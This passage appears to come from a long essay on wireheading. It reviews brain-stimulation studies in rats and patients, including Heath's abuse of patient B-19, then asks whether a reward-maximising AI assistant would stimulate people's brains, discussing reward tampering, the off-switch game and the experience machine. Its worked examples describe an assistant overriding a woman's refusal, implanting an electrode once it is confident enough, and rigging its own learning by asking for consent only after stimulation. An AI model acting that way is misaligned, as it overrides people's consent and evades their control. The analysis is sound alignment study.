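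In *Toxicity Associated With Long-term Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine Self-administration in the Rat*, Bozarth and Wise (1985) found that most rats with unlimited access to cocaine died within a month, and that fewer died on heroin. But cocaine is poisonous in large amounts, so these deaths do not show that the rats valued the drug above staying alive. An electrode has no comparable overdose, so an animal that died from using one would die mostly from neglecting needs such as food and sleep.

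The rat evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the popular one. With electrodes in certain places, some rats will starve if food is available only when they can also stimulate themselves.

### Robert Heath's patients

Researchers soon found that cats and monkeys would also work for stimulation. *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (Bursten and Delgado, 1958) was among the first studies in monkeys. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, ran the first well-known tests in people. He began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. Many had schizophrenia, and some were hardly able to understand what he proposed or to refuse it. His experiments on them went well beyond treating their illnesses.

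In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath reports giving two men portable devices with buttons that stimulated different parts of the brain. One man, who had narcolepsy and fell asleep without warning, preferred the septal button. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but the orgasm never came, and he sometimes pressed the button frantically to reach it. The button also kept him awake. He wore the device while working part-time as a nightclub entertainer, which suggests that he approved of having it and that he could do other things while it was within reach.

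The other man had epilepsy. The button he pressed most often stimulated part of his thalamus, in the middle of the brain, and made him irritable. He said that it brought him close to recalling a memory, and that he kept pressing to make the memory clear. He found septal stimulation more pleasant but chose it less often, so counting his presses would have given the wrong idea of which button he liked best.

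Heath's most notorious case is patient B-19, a young gay man with epilepsy and a history of depression and drug use. *Septal Stimulation for the Initiation of Heterosexual Behavior in a Homosexual Male* (1972) describes how Moan and Heath set out to change his sexual orientation, which was not an illness. They stimulated his brain, showed him heterosexual pornography, and then paid a woman to have sex with him in the laboratory while they recorded from his electrodes. This was an abuse of a vulnerable patient, whatever he had agreed to.

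When B-19 controlled the button, he pressed it more than a thousand times in a session. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth. He protested when the researchers took the device away and begged to stimulate himself a few more times. His pleas show that he wanted more at that moment, but they are weak evidence that he endorsed that desire. Drunk people also ask for another drink, and the researchers, who had a theory to prove, decided what went into the record.

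*Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* mentions other patients of the period whose electrodes produced "extreme euphoria", relief from pain or a sense of well-being. Several with electrodes towards the front of the brain said they wanted to marry the investigator. The review notes that there were few reports of what patients felt, and it gives little detail about them.

### A stimulator at home

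*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes the human case closest to Russell's prediction. To treat a woman's chronic pain, doctors put an electrode in her thalamus and gave her a control that she could adjust herself. She soon noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she ran the device at about three-quarters of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. Like Heath's patient with narcolepsy, she became aroused but did not reach orgasm.

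At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and stopped washing. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger. Some bursts set off episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat, but she kept using them. She later suffered attacks of anxiety and long periods in which she did almost nothing.

She plainly did not endorse all of this, because she sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator. Each time, she soon demanded it back. An assistant that obeyed her latest request would have repeatedly taken the stimulator away and returned it.

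### A patient who wanted to be a little happier

Doctors now treat several illnesses with deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device delivers a continuous current. The patient usually does not control the dose from moment to moment. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in his dopamine-rich nucleus accumbens. As a doctor raised the voltage step by step, the man felt happier and less anxious. At the highest setting the happiness was overwhelming, and he did not want to stay there. He and the doctor settled on a lower setting.

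The next day, the man said he felt well but asked the doctor to turn the device up so he would feel a bit happier in the coming weeks. The doctor refused. The man accepted this and went home with the setting unchanged.

His request differs from B-19's pleas and the woman's demands. He was calm, had tried the higher settings and rejected the most extreme, and gave a reason anyone could understand. Synofzik and colleagues ask whether a doctor should increase someone's happiness beyond what treating the illness requires. Whatever the answer for doctors, his request looks like a considered preference, and an assistant could not dismiss it just because he was asking for brain stimulation.

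These cases cover only five people, all of them ill. Their electrodes were in at least three brain regions, and four of the five reports predate 1990. None of the five stimulated themselves to death, but doctors or relatives could intervene in every case, so this does not refute Russell. It does mean that his "probably" rests mostly on evidence from rats. The woman's case shows that a person can lose control of her use of a stimulator at home. The man with narcolepsy had his own device but apparently did not lose control of his life in that way.

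### How much of it was pleasure?

Norgren explains that when Olds made his discovery, psychologists treated reinforcement as another word for reward and took reward to mean pleasure. On that view, a rat that presses a lever thousands of times an hour must be feeling great pleasure. Berridge, however, thinks the electrodes in the classic cases produced much more wanting than liking.

The human reports give him some support. Stimulation made B-19 want sex and more stimulation, but in the published accounts he says little that sounds like a description of intense pleasure. Two other patients kept feeling close to orgasm but never reached it. The man with epilepsy pressed most for a feeling that annoyed him. These reports are consistent with the electrode making patients want more stimulation without satisfying them.

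*What Psychological Process Mediates Feeding Evoked by Electrical Stimulation of the Lateral Hypothalamus?* (Berridge and Valenstein, 1991) reports a more direct test in rats. The test used electrodes that made rats eat, and rats will usually also press a lever for this kind of stimulation. If the current made food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more when they tasted sugar. They did not, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust. The current made them eat more, but they seemed to like the food no better than before.

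*Are wireheads happy?*, a forum post by a writer called Yvain, draws too strong a conclusion from the research on wanting and liking. It warns that you could have a black-market surgeon wire up your brain and end up not happy at all, just desperate to keep the current running. But Moan and Heath described B-19 as almost overwhelmed by euphoria, though they were hardly neutral observers. The woman with the thalamic electrode enjoyed the erotic sensations at first, and the man with the accumbens electrode said he felt happy.

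Norgren mentions a 1936 study in which Erna and Frederic Gibbs stimulated more than 400 sites in cats' brains. Stimulating three of these sites made the cats purr. All three were in the posterior lateral hypothalamus, where Olds later found that rats press fastest. Cats also purr when they are hurt or frightened, so the purring is only weak evidence of pleasure.

Many electrodes probably produce both wanting and pleasure. Olds estimated that his current fired cells at least half a millimetre from the tip, and a region that size contains many kinds of cells. Berridge is right that pressing for stimulation does not prove that it feels good. But his argument does not rule out that stimulation can feel good, or that a better-placed electrode would produce much more pleasure than those in the classic cases.

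### Punishment, sugar and company

Most rats in the early experiments lived in boxes with little besides a pedal. More recent experiments have tested what animals do when the reward has a drawback or when they have an alternative.

Pascoli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, altered mice so that light would activate their dopamine neurons, and let them press a lever to turn on the light. This is much more precise than an electrode, which activates whatever neurons are nearby. The mice pressed eagerly. When some of the presses also delivered an electric shock to the feet, only some of the mice kept pressing.

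In the mice that kept pressing despite the shocks, the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in weighing outcomes, to the dorsal striatum had become stronger. When Pascoli and colleagues strengthened the same connections in mice that had given up, those mice began to press despite the shocks too. Weakening the connections in persistent mice had the opposite effect. So dopamine stimulation was enough to make all the mice press, but compulsion depended on a further change that happened in only some of them. If people are similar, knowing that someone has an electrode wouldn't be enough to predict whether they would lose control.

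*Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir et al., 2007) reports that 94 per cent of rats preferred a drink sweetened with saccharin when they had to choose between it and an injection of cocaine. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference, and rats that had been taking increasing amounts of the drug also showed it. Saccharin has no calories, so the reward they preferred was, like cocaine, of no use to their bodies.

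In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between a drug, such as methamphetamine or heroin, and a short time with another rat. The rats chose company almost every time, even those that scored high on a test of addiction modelled on the one psychiatrists use for people. They chose company less often when the researchers delayed it or paired it with a foot shock.

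These results are strong evidence that animals don't always prefer an artificial reward. But neither team offered brain stimulation, so the results don't show that animals would choose sugar or company over it. Stimulation arrives the instant the animal presses, whereas an injected drug takes some seconds to act, and delaying stimulation by even one second can reduce how much a rat presses for it. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats did have an alternative to stimulation, which was the food they needed to survive.

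Having alternatives doesn't protect everyone either. The woman with the thalamic electrode lived with her family and still spent whole days stimulating herself. Her relatives helped by taking the device when she asked, but they would also have had to keep it from her when she changed her mind.

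## Does serving the reward signal lead to stimulating the brain?

In the experiments and treatments above, an animal, a patient or a doctor controlled the current, whereas the wireheading objection is about an assistant controlling it. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to turn this into a precise goal. A summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, describes how such attempts could fail. If the goal is to make people smile, the AI paralyses their faces or, if the programmer forbids it to interfere with facial muscles, stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. This is much the same way Hibbard's plan failed. If the goal is to make people happy, the AI implants electrodes in their pleasure centres and keeps them in a permanent "bliss loop".

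Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that the AI does what it was asked to do, but in a destructive way that nobody foresaw. The smiling cases clearly fit this, because the programmer wanted happy people and got paralysed faces. The electrodes are a harder case, because if the programmer had asked for a high reward signal, the AI would have provided exactly that.

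### The premises

The objection to the reward proposal can be set out as an argument:

1. The assistant's objective is to make a person's reward signal as high as possible over her life.
2. Direct stimulation would raise the signal more than anything the assistant could do in the ordinary way.
3. The assistant is able to stimulate her brain, and nothing else in its objective outweighs the gain.
4. Therefore, the assistant will stimulate her brain.

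The premise about what stimulation can do is plausible but unproven. Some of Olds's rats pressed the lever until they were exhausted, but those with septal electrodes were sated after about a thousand presses a day. Neurons also have a maximum firing rate, so an electrode may not produce a much higher peak than a very good meal does, though its current could stay on long after a meal ends. Nobody has measured what continuous stimulation does to a person's reward signal over decades, and the brain might adapt. But a capable assistant could look for better sites and methods than researchers had in the 1950s.

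An assistant that counted reward over a whole life would have a strong reason to keep the person alive, so she would not starve as the rats did. The assistant would feed her, treat her illnesses and prevent bedsores. She might live to a hundred in excellent health without ever doing anything again.

A designer could try to make the premise about the assistant's abilities and other objectives false, for example by forbidding it to use electrodes. This might be enough for an assistant that only orders groceries. A more capable one could use drugs instead, or, if the designer banned those too, some method that nobody had thought to ban. The same problem arises when Bostrom's programmer protects the facial muscles. A ban on raising the signal "directly" would cover every method, but the designer would have to define "directly".

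The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise about the assistant's objective. The assistant would have no reason to use even a powerful, available electrode unless its objective gave it one. If its objective does, every safeguard has to restrain an assistant that would gain by getting around it.

### A learner inside the head

Butlin considers a reason to think that anyone who chooses reward as the target must accept this premise. It comes from Andrew Barto, a computer scientist who helped develop reinforcement learning. In the theory's usual diagram, an agent acts on an environment, and a "critic" in the environment sends back a reward signal. (This critic supplies the reward, unlike the critic discussed earlier, which learns to predict it.) But nothing outside an animal sends it a reward signal, as Juechems and Summerfield's reward paradox highlights.

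Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, answers as he did with Singh and Lewis, by counting the rest of the animal's body and brain as part of the learner's environment. As *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* puts it, "The critic is in an animal's head." A pat on the head, drinking when thirsty, or merely recalling a memory may trigger a reward signal.

On this view, the learner receives a signal but no information about where it came from. If an electric current raises the signal, the learner is in the same position as if the animal had found food. Standard theory defines the best behaviour as whatever brings the most reward, so it implies that a brain under constant stimulation is doing extremely well. Barto counts it as a strength of the framework that it can accommodate the effects of brain stimulation and addictive drugs on behaviour. Butlin draws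 the unwelcome implication that stimulation could produce a high-reward life.

The implication follows only if "reward" means the reward signal. Barto recommends distinguishing rewards from reward signals. He cites Schultz, who defines rewards as objects or events that make us come back for more, and reward signals as what reward neurons produce. In these terms, a woman with an electrode in her brain gets very strong reward signals but no rewards. Butlin's reward function also counts against the implication, because it assigns value to stimuli, and a current that sets the signal directly is not a stimulus the function has evaluated.

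Barto's picture shows that the learning part of her brain receives the same signal whether or not an electrode produced it. But the assistant is outside her head and can detect the electrode, so its designer can give it an objective that depends on how the signal arose.

### A garden, a simulation and an electrode

Suppose a woman likes gardening and an assistant can give her one of three afternoons. It can help her in her real garden, which produces a reward signal of 5. It can put her in a perfect simulation of a better garden, with no slugs, which produces a signal of 8. Or it can switch on an electrode in her brain while she lies in a bare room, which produces a signal of 100. This example is not from any of the cited sources, and its numbers are arbitrary.

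The assistant's choice depends on how its designer scores the afternoons. The designer could read the reward signal directly. The designer could also apply the woman's reward function to what she perceives, regardless of what her neurons are doing, or apply the same function to what is really there.

| Afternoon | The signal | Her reward function applied to what she perceives | Her reward function applied to what is really there |
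|---|---|---|---|
| Real garden | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Perfect simulation | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Electrode | 100 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that maximised the reward signal would use the electrode. If it judged the options by what she perceives, it would give the electrode no value, because she would perceive only a bare room, and it would choose the simulation instead. It would help her in the garden only if it judged the options by what is really there.

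So direct stimulation and the experience machine are separate objections. The experience machine, imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick, gives people any experience they like while they lie connected to it. A designer can fully answer the objection about electrodes by scoring what the woman perceives, and still build an assistant that would put her in the machine. Whether people would be right to refuse the machine is another question.

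*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction for artificial agents, between tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs. The electrodes in Olds and Milner's rats are its example of the first, and virtual reality is its example of the second. It illustrates both with a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent can step on a tile that changes whether rocks earn +1 or −1. It gets the most reward by setting both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collecting everything. In another version, a tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, as if the agent had taped a picture to its camera. There, it gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. These agents tamper with their own rewards,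 whereas the assistant would be tampering with someone else's.

An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), distinguishes only two kinds of agent. One maximises its reward signal, and the other maximises a function of the state of the world. The paper remarks that the first would enter the experience machine and the second would not. This is right, but the division leaves out the agent in the middle column of the table, which would refuse the electrode but enter the machine.

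The electrode's zero in that column depends on two assumptions. One is that her reward function assigns no worth to the pleasure of stimulation itself. Butlin notes that the relationship between pleasure and reward is uncertain, and that if pleasure *is* reward, any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, including one in something like an experience machine. In that case, an electrode that felt wonderful would score well even if the woman saw only a bare room.

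The other assumption is that perception ends and evaluation begins at some definite place in the brain. Stimulating her visual system to make her see roses would count as a simulation, and stimulating the neurons that carry the reward signal would count as wireheading. Many electrodes would fall somewhere between the two. Hunger changes how food smells as well as how rewarding it is to eat, and a drug can act in many places at once.

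### What is the reward about?

Scoring what is really there gives the answer most people would want, but it is the hardest method to carry out. When a person is in a garden, the brain's reward function responds only to signals from the eyes, nose and skin. To apply that function to the world, the assistant has to know which thing the response is about.

The calorie-free saccharin that rats preferred to cocaine is a simple example of the problem. If a rat's reward is about sweetness, saccharin provides it, but if the reward is about sugar, saccharin is a fake and a rat that drinks it is in a very simple experience machine. The rat's brain responds in both cases, so we can't use that response to determine which one the reward is about.

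The same question applies to the woman's garden. Her reward might be about living plants, the colour green, fresh air, or seeing her work make a difference. Plastic roses in a real flower bed would score 5 if her reward is about colour and 0 if it is about living plants. A simulation might score well if her reward is about making progress at something difficult, since her progress in the simulation could be real.

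While she was learning, living plants, green light on the retina and fresh air came together nearly every time. So even if reward is about whatever normally caused it during learning, as one suggestion has it, her history does not show which of the three it is about. Philosophers of mind face a similar puzzle about what any mental representation refers to.

Another suggestion is that reward is about whatever the response evolved to detect. Sweetness would then be about calories, which seems reasonable. But sexual pleasure would presumably be about reproduction, so an assistant that scored whether the thing a reward is about was actually present would give sex with contraception a zero. The assistant would again be serving fitness, which is plainly not people's objective.

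A more appealing suggestion is to ask the woman. She can say that she wants real roses and doesn't mind whether they come from seeds or cuttings. This may well be the right answer, but it comes from her learned values rather than from the reward function.

Engineers who build artificial agents can avoid this difficulty because they know what they want the reward to encourage. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of achieving the objectives the reward is meant to encourage. It separates this from cases in which the measurement works as designed but captures the objective badly. Both descriptions assume that someone intended the reward to serve an objective.

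Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its reward function when it breaks the conditions under which the user intended the function to work, and that a standard mathematical description of the agent and its environment is not enough to identify tampering. Whether an agent is tampering with its inputs also depends on what the designer intended. An agent that turns its head changes the relationship between the world and what it sees, but this is not tampering, because it is within the range of variation that the designer intended. Nobody intended anything by the woman's reward function, so it has no such range. Her spectacles, a sunlamp in winter and a headset that shows her a garden all change what reaches her brain. Most people would accept the spectacles and hesitate over the headset, but her reward function does not determine where to draw the line.

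Everitt and colleagues also discuss Hibbard's idea of basing an agent's reward on its beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that knows it has taped a picture of a diamond to its camera does not believe that it has a diamond. The assistant could likewise apply the woman's reward function to its own accurate beliefs, including that she is wearing a headset. But her reward function would then have to interpret those beliefs correctly, and it evolved to interpret sights and smells. Someone would have to translate "she is wearing a headset that shows roses" into terms that the function could score, and decide in the process whether the roses need to be real.

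### What a refusal tells the assistant

All this assumes that the designer chooses the target. In an assistance game, the assistant has to infer the target, represented by the unknown θ. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the assistant does not adopt the human's wants as its own. If she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her some, not start wanting coffee itself. The paper also proves that the assistant can act optimally using only the current situation and its current belief about θ. So what the human says or does matters only through its physical effects and its effect on that belief.

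Suppose the assistant thinks θ is either "signal" or "learned values", with even odds. It offers the woman an electrode and she refuses. If her objective were the signal, she would nearly always accept, so a refusal has a probability of 0.05. If her objective were her learned values, a refusal would have a probability of 0.95. (This example and its continuation below are again not from the cited authors.) By Bayes' rule, the assistant's belief in "signal" becomes:

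(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05

One refusal has taken the assistant from even odds to 19 to 1 against the signal.

The figure of 0.05 favours the assistance game because it relies on the game's assumption that the human knows θ. Nobody can observe her own reward signal, and few people know what an electrode would do to it. A woman who wanted the highest possible signal might still refuse the electrode because she feared surgery. If such a woman would refuse 60 per cent of the time, a refusal would lower the assistant's belief that she wants the highest signal only to about 0.39.

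Even if the assistant assigns only a 5 per cent probability to her objective being the reward signal, that may not protect her from the electrode. Suppose an afternoon in the garden is worth 5 whether her objective is the signal or her learned values, while the electrode is worth 100 if her objective is the signal and 0 if it is her learned values. The electrode's expected value is then 5, the same as the garden's, so the assistant would have no preference between gardening and an operation she has just refused.

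A score of 0 is surely too high for surgery that goes against everything she cares about. If the score is −50 instead, the electrode is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (−50) = −42.5 after her refusal, and the assistant helps her in the garden. But nothing in the model determines how a unit of reward signal compares with a unit of learned value, so the designer has to decide. If the designer let the signal reach 10,000, the assistant would choose the electrode again.

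### When the designer fixes the target

As Russell noted, an assistant that is unsure of a person's objective does not expect to lose by letting her switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this holds if she decides rationally. The robot in the game can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her decision. If it thinks the plan could be good or bad for her, it expects to do better by waiting, because she will stop it only when the plan is bad.

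The assistant faces a similar choice in a version of the gardening example. It can implant the electrode without asking, ask the gardener and do as she says, or leave her to her gardening. When asked, she gives the wrong answer for her objective 5 per cent of the time. If her objective is the signal, asking is worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 5 = 95.25. If it is her learned values, asking is worth 0.05 × (−50) + 0.95 × 5 = 2.25. The table shows the average of these values, weighted by how likely the assistant thinks each objective is.

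| Belief in "signal" before asking | Implant without asking | Ask and obey | Leave her to garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 48.75 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 85 | 85.95 | 5 |
| 1 | 100 | 95.25 | 5 |

At even odds, asking is by far the best option. If the designer has fixed the signal as the target in advance, the assistant assigns that target a probability of 1, and asking only gives the woman a chance to make a mistake. The probability of "learned values" stays at zero however often she refuses, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. The assistant can only treat each refusal as an error.

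Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain of the human's objective does best by deferring to her only if she is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The car is certain of its objective, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is meeting it. An assistant that was certain its target was the reward signal would likewise have to regard any adult who refused an electrode as a poor judge.

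With these numbers, the assistant stops asking and implants the electrode once its belief in "signal" passes about 0.92, well before it is certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The example shows that being uncertain is not always enough. How much uncertainty the assistant needs depends on how often people make mistakes and how much it thinks is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

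The assistant would still have some reason to listen to the woman. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot may know a human's objective exactly and still lack a fact that the human knows. If the woman said that a metal clip in her brain made the operation dangerous, an assistant that served her signal would have reason to take that into account. But it would learn nothing about her signal from "I don't want it", unless the remark suggests that she would struggle.

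If the signal is the assistant's fixed target, leaving the assistant unsure what produces it would restore only some of its deference. The assistant would have a reason to ask whether she prefers roses or tomatoes, but not whether she wants the electrode, which yields 100 whatever her tastes are. The uncertainty would even favour the electrode, because the garden might disappoint her.

### Asking after the current is on

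An assistant that is still learning its target can also go wrong by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. A banker's rewards are easier to get, so the child can expect a reward of 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", she can get the easier career by asking her mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

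The assistant could do something similar by choosing when to ask. Before the operation, the gardener would probably refuse. Afterwards, she might plead for more current, as Heath's patient B-19 did. If the assistant treats this "yes" as if she had said it before the operation, its belief in "signal" rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and it appears to have her consent. But if the current makes nearly everyone say yes, whatever their objective was, her answer is equally likely under both hypotheses and the belief should stay at 0.5.

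Everitt and Hutter propose a test that would catch this mistake. Deciding to look in the fridge should not change your belief about whether there is milk, though seeing milk should. Similarly, an assistant should not take an action if it can predict that the action will shift its average belief about the person's objective. Suppose the assistant now gives "signal" a probability of 0.5. It expects the woman to say yes 95 per cent of the time after stimulation. If she said yes, it would give "signal" a probability of 0.95, and if she said no, 0.05. Its average belief after the operation would be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. This differs from 0.5, so the test rules out the operation.

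The test works only if the assistant predicts her answers well, and it does not show which answers express what she really wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes coercive brain surgery and drug injections as a form of human wireheading, in which a machine overrides a person's reward function. In its model, the person behaves differently after the intervention but her true reward function stays the same, so her new behaviour is not evidence of what is good for her. That is a sensible way to describe B-19's pleas, but the pleas are also consistent with the operation having changed what he wanted.

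The test also does not constrain an assistant whose designer has already settled on the signal. The assistant's belief is 1 both before and after the operation, whatever the woman says, so the average does not change and the test allows the operation.

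## Does refusing the experience machine show that people value more than felt reward?

An assistant scored on what a woman perceives would have no reason to use an electrode, but it would put her in a simulated garden if she found that more rewarding than her real one. Many people think this would wrong her even if she never found out. The best-known argument for this view is the experience machine, from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

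Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. You are actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You pick your experiences in advance and, once connected, you believe they are real. Other people can connect too, so nobody needs you to stay outside to look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

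Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. And the machine confines us to a world that people have made, without contact with any deeper reality.

The wish to do things is the most convincing of these reasons because it depends on no unusual beliefs. A gardener who wants to grow roses grows none in the tank. The point about character is more doubtful, because if the machine lets her make decisions, she could bravely face a simulated danger that she takes to be real. Contact with a deeper reality will matter most to people who think there is one, and Nozick had in mind religious believers and some users of psychedelic drugs.

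### From refusing the machine to choosing a target

Nozick's argument threatens hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person who lives it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* distinguishes a bad version of the argument from a better one. The bad version is that most reasonable people value reality, so reality is good for them. This doesn't follow. Most people also value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about it is not making a mistake. The better version starts from people's willingness to give up a great deal of pleasure to stay in touch with reality. On this version, the best explanation of that willingness is that reality matters to them for its own sake, and the best explanation of why it matters to them is that it is good for them.

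If so, an assistant that maximised felt reward would make people's lives worse by putting them in the machine. This would be a problem for Butlin, who accepts a target only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person. But a critic of the reward proposal need not claim anything about what is good for people, because in an assistance game the assistant serves what the human wants. If the gardener wants real roses for their own sake, felt reward is the wrong target for her, even if hedonists are right that real roses do her no more good than simulated ones.

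Both arguments assume that people would refuse because they care about something besides how their lives feel. Nozick never tested this.

### Students who were already inside

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking the reverse question: would you leave a machine you were already in? Felipe De Brigard (2010) put it to 72 American undergraduates. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. In the part reproduced in *A response to experience machine* (2022), he says his company connected you by mistake, in someone else's place. You can go back to your real life, or you can stay and he will remove your memory of the conversation.

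De Brigard told a third of the students nothing about their real lives, a third that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The middle columns of the table, which are not his, show what a student would choose if she cared only about pleasure or only about reality.

| Life outside the machine | If only pleasure matters | If only reality matters | Students who stayed |
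|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner | stay | leave | 87% |
| No description | either | leave | 46% |
| Artist in Monaco | leave | leave | 50% |

The prison result is unsurprising because a person can value reality and still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the figure from the prison version, in which 13 per cent chose reality, and this makes the effect of reversing the question look larger than it was.

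The Monaco result is stranger, because half of the students turned down a life that was both real and presumably more pleasant. Someone who cared about pleasure, reality or both should have left the machine. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. On his account, people refuse to enter Nozick's machine and refuse to leave De Brigard's for the same reason. This explanation counts against Nozick, but it doesn't support the view that people simply want the most pleasure.

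The experiment had only 24 students in each group, so the difference between 46 and 50 per cent is one student. The true share for the 50 per cent result could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

Status quo bias also cannot explain every refusal. In a separate survey, 84 per cent of people refused to enter Nozick's machine, and 54 per cent of De Brigard's students chose to leave theirs when they knew nothing about the life outside. If the same people had answered both questions this way, at least 84 + 54 − 100 = 38 per cent would have chosen reality both times. This calculation comes from neither survey and is rough, because De Brigard's machine offered the life the student already had, while Nozick's offered any life the person liked.

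De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the explanation and points to users of Second Life, an online virtual world, who find meaning in simulated experiences. But those users know they are in a simulation, and the people they meet there are real, so someone could enjoy Second Life and still refuse the experience machine.

### Choosing for Boris

Dan Weijers, who ran the survey in which 84 per cent refused, had also blamed status quo bias. But reversing the story makes the machine the status quo, so the bias then favours the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he therefore tried to write a story that favoured neither side.

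Weijers asked people to imagine a stranger called Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers told people to assume that the machines always work perfectly, and asked which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and everyone else.

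Of the 79 people who answered Nozick's original question, 16 per cent chose the machine for themselves. Of the 82 who were asked to choose for Boris, a stranger, 54.5 per cent chose it for him. Weijers (2018) breaks this increase into steps in a later set of slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*. Rewriting the story to remove distractions added about 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added another 12, and neutralising the status quo added 12 more. So less than a third of the increase came from neutralising the status quo.

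Weijers concludes that people's reactions to the machine give us no strong reason to reject hedonism. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) add that the "vast majority" who prefer reality disappears when the question is free of confounding factors. It does, but 45 per cent of people still didn't pick the machine for Boris, and nearly all of them should have if they thought that only pleasure was good for him. A designer of assistants doesn't need a majority either, since an assistant that serves one woman has to get only her objective right.

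The people who did pick the machine may also care about reality. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) points out that someone can think reality is good for Boris but that a large gain in pleasure is better. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) suggests that people are working out a trade-off when they answer rather than reporting an intuition about what is valuable.

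Rowland tested this by changing the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 chose the real life for him. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a severe mistake that Rowland offered no box for "it makes no difference". But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and most of the explanations were that reality matters in itself.

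A better objection, also in the encyclopedia, is that people give up no pleasure by choosing reality in this version. Someone who thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that reality matters has a reason to choose it and no reason to choose the machine. Rowland's 90 per cent therefore measures how many people give reality at least a little weight. Weijers's 45 per cent is a better guide to how many would give up a lot of pleasure for it.

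### A pill instead of a tank

People may refuse the machine just because they dislike the idea of a tank. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less disruptive options. They found that 29 per cent of people accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, 53 per cent accepted a pill that produced pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent accepted a pill that would improve how well they functioned.

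The experience pill changes a person's feelings without changing her perception of the world, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A woman who took it would still see that her kitchen was on fire, but she might feel delighted about it. This makes the pill closer to a mild form of wireheading than to a smaller experience machine. The man who asked his doctor to turn up his implant so that he would feel a bit happier wanted much the same thing.

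About half of those surveyed would accept some artificial pleasure if they could go on with their lives. More of them would take the pill than enter the machine, which suggests that people object partly to losing touch with the world, although a pill is also more familiar and less frightening than a tank. The popularity of the other pill, which improves people's abilities, is harder to interpret. People may want abilities for their own sake, or because they expect that being more capable would make them happier.

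### Distrust and other people

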